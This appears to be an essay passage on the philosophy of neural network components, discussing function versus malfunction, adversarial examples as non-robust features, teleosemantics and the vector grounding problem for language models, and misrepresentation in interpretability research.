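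Suppose an error in copying a trained network's file changes one weight from 0.8 to −0.8, and a component that used to raise the score of the right answer now lowers it. If training gives components functions, this component is malfunctioning. Without damage of this kind, however, a trained component applies the same calculation to every input, so it can't work properly on one photograph and malfunction on the next.

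Further training makes it harder to judge whether a component is malfunctioning. Garson warns that a part may look dysfunctional relative to one selection process while performing a function it got from another. For example, instruction tuning may make a component worse at predicting Internet text because the tuning favoured a different effect.

The causal-role account does not use a component's past to set a standard for what it should do. An engineer who accepts the account can still say that the component with the wrong weight no longer makes its usual contribution to correct answers, which is enough to find and repair the fault. Whether the change counts as a failure depends on which capacity the engineer is analysing, since the same component now contributes to the network's capacity to make mistakes.

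### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier err. For instance, a network may label a photograph of a dog as a cat after changes to the pixels that no person would notice. Such an error may not be a malfunction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that these errors can come from patterns that really do predict the correct label, although people can't see them.

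"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Each label y is +1 or −1, and a feature's usefulness is the average of y·f(x). A robust feature stays useful even when an attacker makes the most damaging small change to each input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

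Suppose a patch of the picture is always 0.1 brighter than average when the label is +1 and 0.1 darker when it is −1. The animal's outline gives a much stronger signal, +1 or −1, but it matches the label only 90% of the time. After scaling, the patch has a usefulness of 1 and the outline 0.8. If an attacker can shift either signal by 0.2, the patch's usefulness falls to −1, but the outline's falls only to 0.6. Ordinary training still favours the patch because nobody attacks the training pictures.

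To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photograph slightly so that an ordinary trained network would put it in a different class, then relabelled it with that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They chose the new labels either at random or by a fixed rule, such as relabelling every dog as a cat. They then trained new networks on these photographs and tested them on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

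| Training photographs | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The result for random labels is open to doubt, because the alterations can weakly link visible features to the new labels. Gabriel Goh found that this link alone gives slight accuracy. The link is unlikely to explain the result for the fixed rule, because a network that learned from visible shapes there would label test images of dogs as cats.

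Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. Ilyas and colleagues used a network called ResNet-50 to make the fixed-rule photographs, then trained five architectures on them. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these photographs. We would expect this if different networks learn similar non-robust features from similar data.

### Is an adversarial error a malfunction?

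Suppose a component responds to a faint texture that usually appears in photographs of cats. If an attacker adds the texture to a photograph of a dog, the component raises the score for "cat", as it did in training. Its weights are intact, so it isn't malfunctioning, just as a fish can bite an angler's lure even if its eyes are healthy.

The component has still failed in one respect. Its response to the texture lowered the loss only because the texture was correlated with the label "cat", so a selected-effects theorist can say that its function is to signal cats. The attack broke that correlation, much as water stops healthy lungs from supplying oxygen. If the component's function were just to respond to the texture, we would have to count its response to the attack as a success, and we would leave out why the response was useful.

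The developers' complaint is about the objective. Ordinary training rewards correct labels on ordinary photographs and doesn't penalise sensitivity to changes that people can't see. The requirement to ignore those changes comes from people, which is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". Developers can add this requirement by training the network to minimise the highest loss that an attacker could cause with a small alteration. Relying on an easily reversed texture is then no longer a good way to lower the loss. So the component in the original network was working as trained, but in conditions that training didn't include and for an objective that left out something the developers wanted.

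This explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates errors that involve non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of weights. Preetum Nakkiran had earlier made adversarial examples that did not transfer to other networks and could not teach a new network to classify photographs. The responses behind such errors probably never lowered the loss, so they are by-products. Researchers can use the relabelling experiment to distinguish the two cases, because a new network can learn to classify real photographs only if the alterations contain useful features.

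Researchers also disagree about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, arguing that if they are as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. The relabelling experiment also concerns information in photographs, not particular components. To assign a function to a component, a researcher would still have to find one that responds to the alteration and show that this response lowered the loss on ordinary photographs.

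### Representation and error

If the component's response to the altered dog is a mistake, the response must in some sense mean "cat". Teleosemantics holds that an internal state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, so the state can be wrong when the tracking fails.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, illustrate this with neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges. The neurons' activity carries information about edges, other parts of the brain use this information to guide behaviour, and selection favoured the neurons because of it. In the Kanizsa triangle illusion, the neurons respond where there is no edge, and so misrepresent what is there. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this a malfunction, using the word more broadly than usual, since the neurons are healthy.

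A representation can be wrong most of the time and still be well designed. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that it makes sense for an animal to have many false alarms about predators if missing one could be fatal. Suppose missing a predator is 100 times as bad as fleeing from nothing. If p is the probability that a predator is there, the animal should flee whenever 100p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above about 1%. Most of its alarms may be false, but they are still about predators. A researcher who labelled the alarm by what was usually present, such as rustling leaves, would mislabel it.

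Teleosemantics has trouble explaining how we represent things that played no part in our evolution, such as celebrities. Garson argues that selection among synapses can help explain this, because it creates new functions that allow the brain to represent new things. Teleosemantics would need a similar argument for neural networks, which have no evolutionary past.

### Do language models refer to the world?

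In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked whether someone who knew no Chinese could learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition would lead only to more Chinese words. He used the example to illustrate the symbol grounding problem, which is how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything apart from what people read into them. Coelho Mollo and Millière call the version for neural networks the vector grounding problem, because language models compute with vectors, or lists of numbers.

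"The Vector Grounding Problem" identifies five things that researchers call "grounding". Four of them connect words to sensory images, other words, another speaker's understanding or a store of facts, but this leaves open what gives those things their own meaning. The fifth, referential grounding, connects a representation to the thing in the world that it is about. On this view, training on pictures as well as text is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's internal states to refer to anything.

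Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state refers to something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. They think language models easily meet the first requirement, because their training text comes from people who have dealt with the world. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they have learned about it from others.

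The second requirement is harder to meet, because predicting the next word is a task about text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the model's proximate function and argue that training can also give it ultimate functions, such as describing the world accurately. Their main argument concerns preference tuning, in which people compare pairs of responses and developers train the model to make the preferred ones more likely. In a simplified example, the judges care only about factual accuracy, and the model gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" equal probability as the capital of Australia. The judges prefer "Canberra", so training strengthens whatever internal states favour that answer, and does so because the answer is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such states acquire the function of tracking facts, but they do not claim that language models understand anything. They also argue that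 next-word prediction alone can sometimes select for such states, though less directly.

The argument from preference tuning depends heavily on the judges, who can reward only what they believe to be accurate. If they share a misconception, training strengthens the states that lead the model to repeat it. A state that tracked the judges' opinions would earn at least as much reward as one that tracked the truth, and more wherever the judges were wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the judges' opinions usually depend on the facts. This reply is convincing for easily checked facts, such as the capital of Australia, but less so for questions that few judges can check.

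The argument also doesn't show which components gain the new function. Preference tuning may mainly strengthen components that had already formed, just as fine-tuning on arithmetic strengthened the heads that track objects in boxes. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved.

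### Horses and cows at night

Even if a network's states can represent things, researchers may have trouble finding out what. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, johnswentworth and Petersen (2025) argue that most interpretability ("interp") research, which studies how a network's parts produce its output, has no way to handle error.

The main example is a person who sees a cow at night and mistakes it for a horse. Suppose a direction in a network's activation space is active for 95 pictures of horses and five of cows at night. A researcher looking for the label that best matches this activity will choose "horse or cow at night", which fits all 100 pictures and so implies that the network made no mistakes. The researcher might also conclude that the direction has several unrelated meanings, when it really represents horses and is sometimes wrong.

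According to johnswentworth and Petersen, a researcher could avoid this by asking what training optimised the direction to do. If training shaped it to be active when horses are present, its response to the cow is an error. johnswentworth isn't sure this is the right solution, but he thinks it at least addresses the problem, unlike matching labels to activity.

In the comments on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, one reader objects that past selection can't rule out that a component represents "horse or cow at night" if no cow at night ever affected selection. The objection is partly right. If the training data included correctly labeled cows at night, responding to them as horses would have raised the loss, which is evidence that the component represents "horse". If the data included none, responding to them never lowered the loss, so that response isn't part of a selected-effect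 function. But in that case the training history would fit "horse-shaped outline" as well as "horse", because the horses in the data had such outlines.

The same reader suggests that function might depend on *future* selection, so that the response is a malfunction if later experience would remove it. Suppose a developer makes two identical copies of a network, trains the first on cows at night and never trains the second again. Oddly, the same response to the same cow would then have been an error in the first copy and correct in the second, even before the extra training began.

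Another reader explains error without appealing to history. On this view, the response to the cow is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions, such as when the observer confidently expects to see a horse once someone turns on a light. If the observer instead expects brown fur or black-and-white spots with equal probability, "horse or cow at night" may be the right description. Researchers can apply this test to a network that restores blurred pictures. If the network draws a mane on a cow, and stops doing so when they suppress the direction, they have good evidence that the direction caused the error. The test doesn't require teleosemantics, but it does require a correct picture to compare with the network's.

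In reply, some readers question whether a single component can be wrong. One suggests that a network could recognise objects perfectly even if each component responded to an unrelated mix, such as horses, cows at night, submarines and tarantula legs, as long as the network combined them properly. Another points out that later components might correct a cat detector that responds to raccoons. Training does shape individual components, but an error that a later component always corrects doesn't hurt the network's performance, so there may be no ordinary word for a component's own task.

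The error may also be in the researchers' measurements. A feature from a sparse autoencoder might respond to raccoons even though the network's own cat detector does not. The reader who raises this possibility suggests testing methods on small networks deliberately trained to have imperfect detectors, for example by penalizing misses more than false alarms. Researchers would then know in advance which responses were errors.

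The most sceptical reply is that interpretability researchers need to know only what a component *does*, including when it responds to the wrong animal. This view is close to the causal-role account, and it is enough for any input they have tested. It helps less when they want to use a label such as "horse" to predict how the network will respond to a new picture.

### Inputs unlike the training data

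Knowing a component's function helps researchers decide what would count as a failure on a new input, but to predict its response they need to know how the component works. Suppose two components both have the function of signalling cats, one by detecting whiskers and the other by detecting pointed ears. They may give the same response to nearly every training photograph, but if a fence hides a cat's whiskers, only the ear detector will respond.

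Knowing a component's function helps a researcher decide which new inputs to try. If a texture detector lowered the loss because a certain texture appeared with cats in the training data, a researcher should test it on cats without the texture and on other animals with it. A head that continues repeated phrases can be tested on a text where a phrase ends differently the second time, such as one that mentions "Mrs Dursley" and then "Mrs Potter". In both cases, the researcher works out what had to be true of the training data for the component's effect to be useful, then tries inputs where it isn't true.

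Researchers can also use a component's function to predict the effect of further training. If the new data include correctly labelled cows at night, the horse detector's response to them will raise the loss, so training should weaken that response or change later components to correct it. The response may persist if the new data contain no such cows, because it will not raise the loss.
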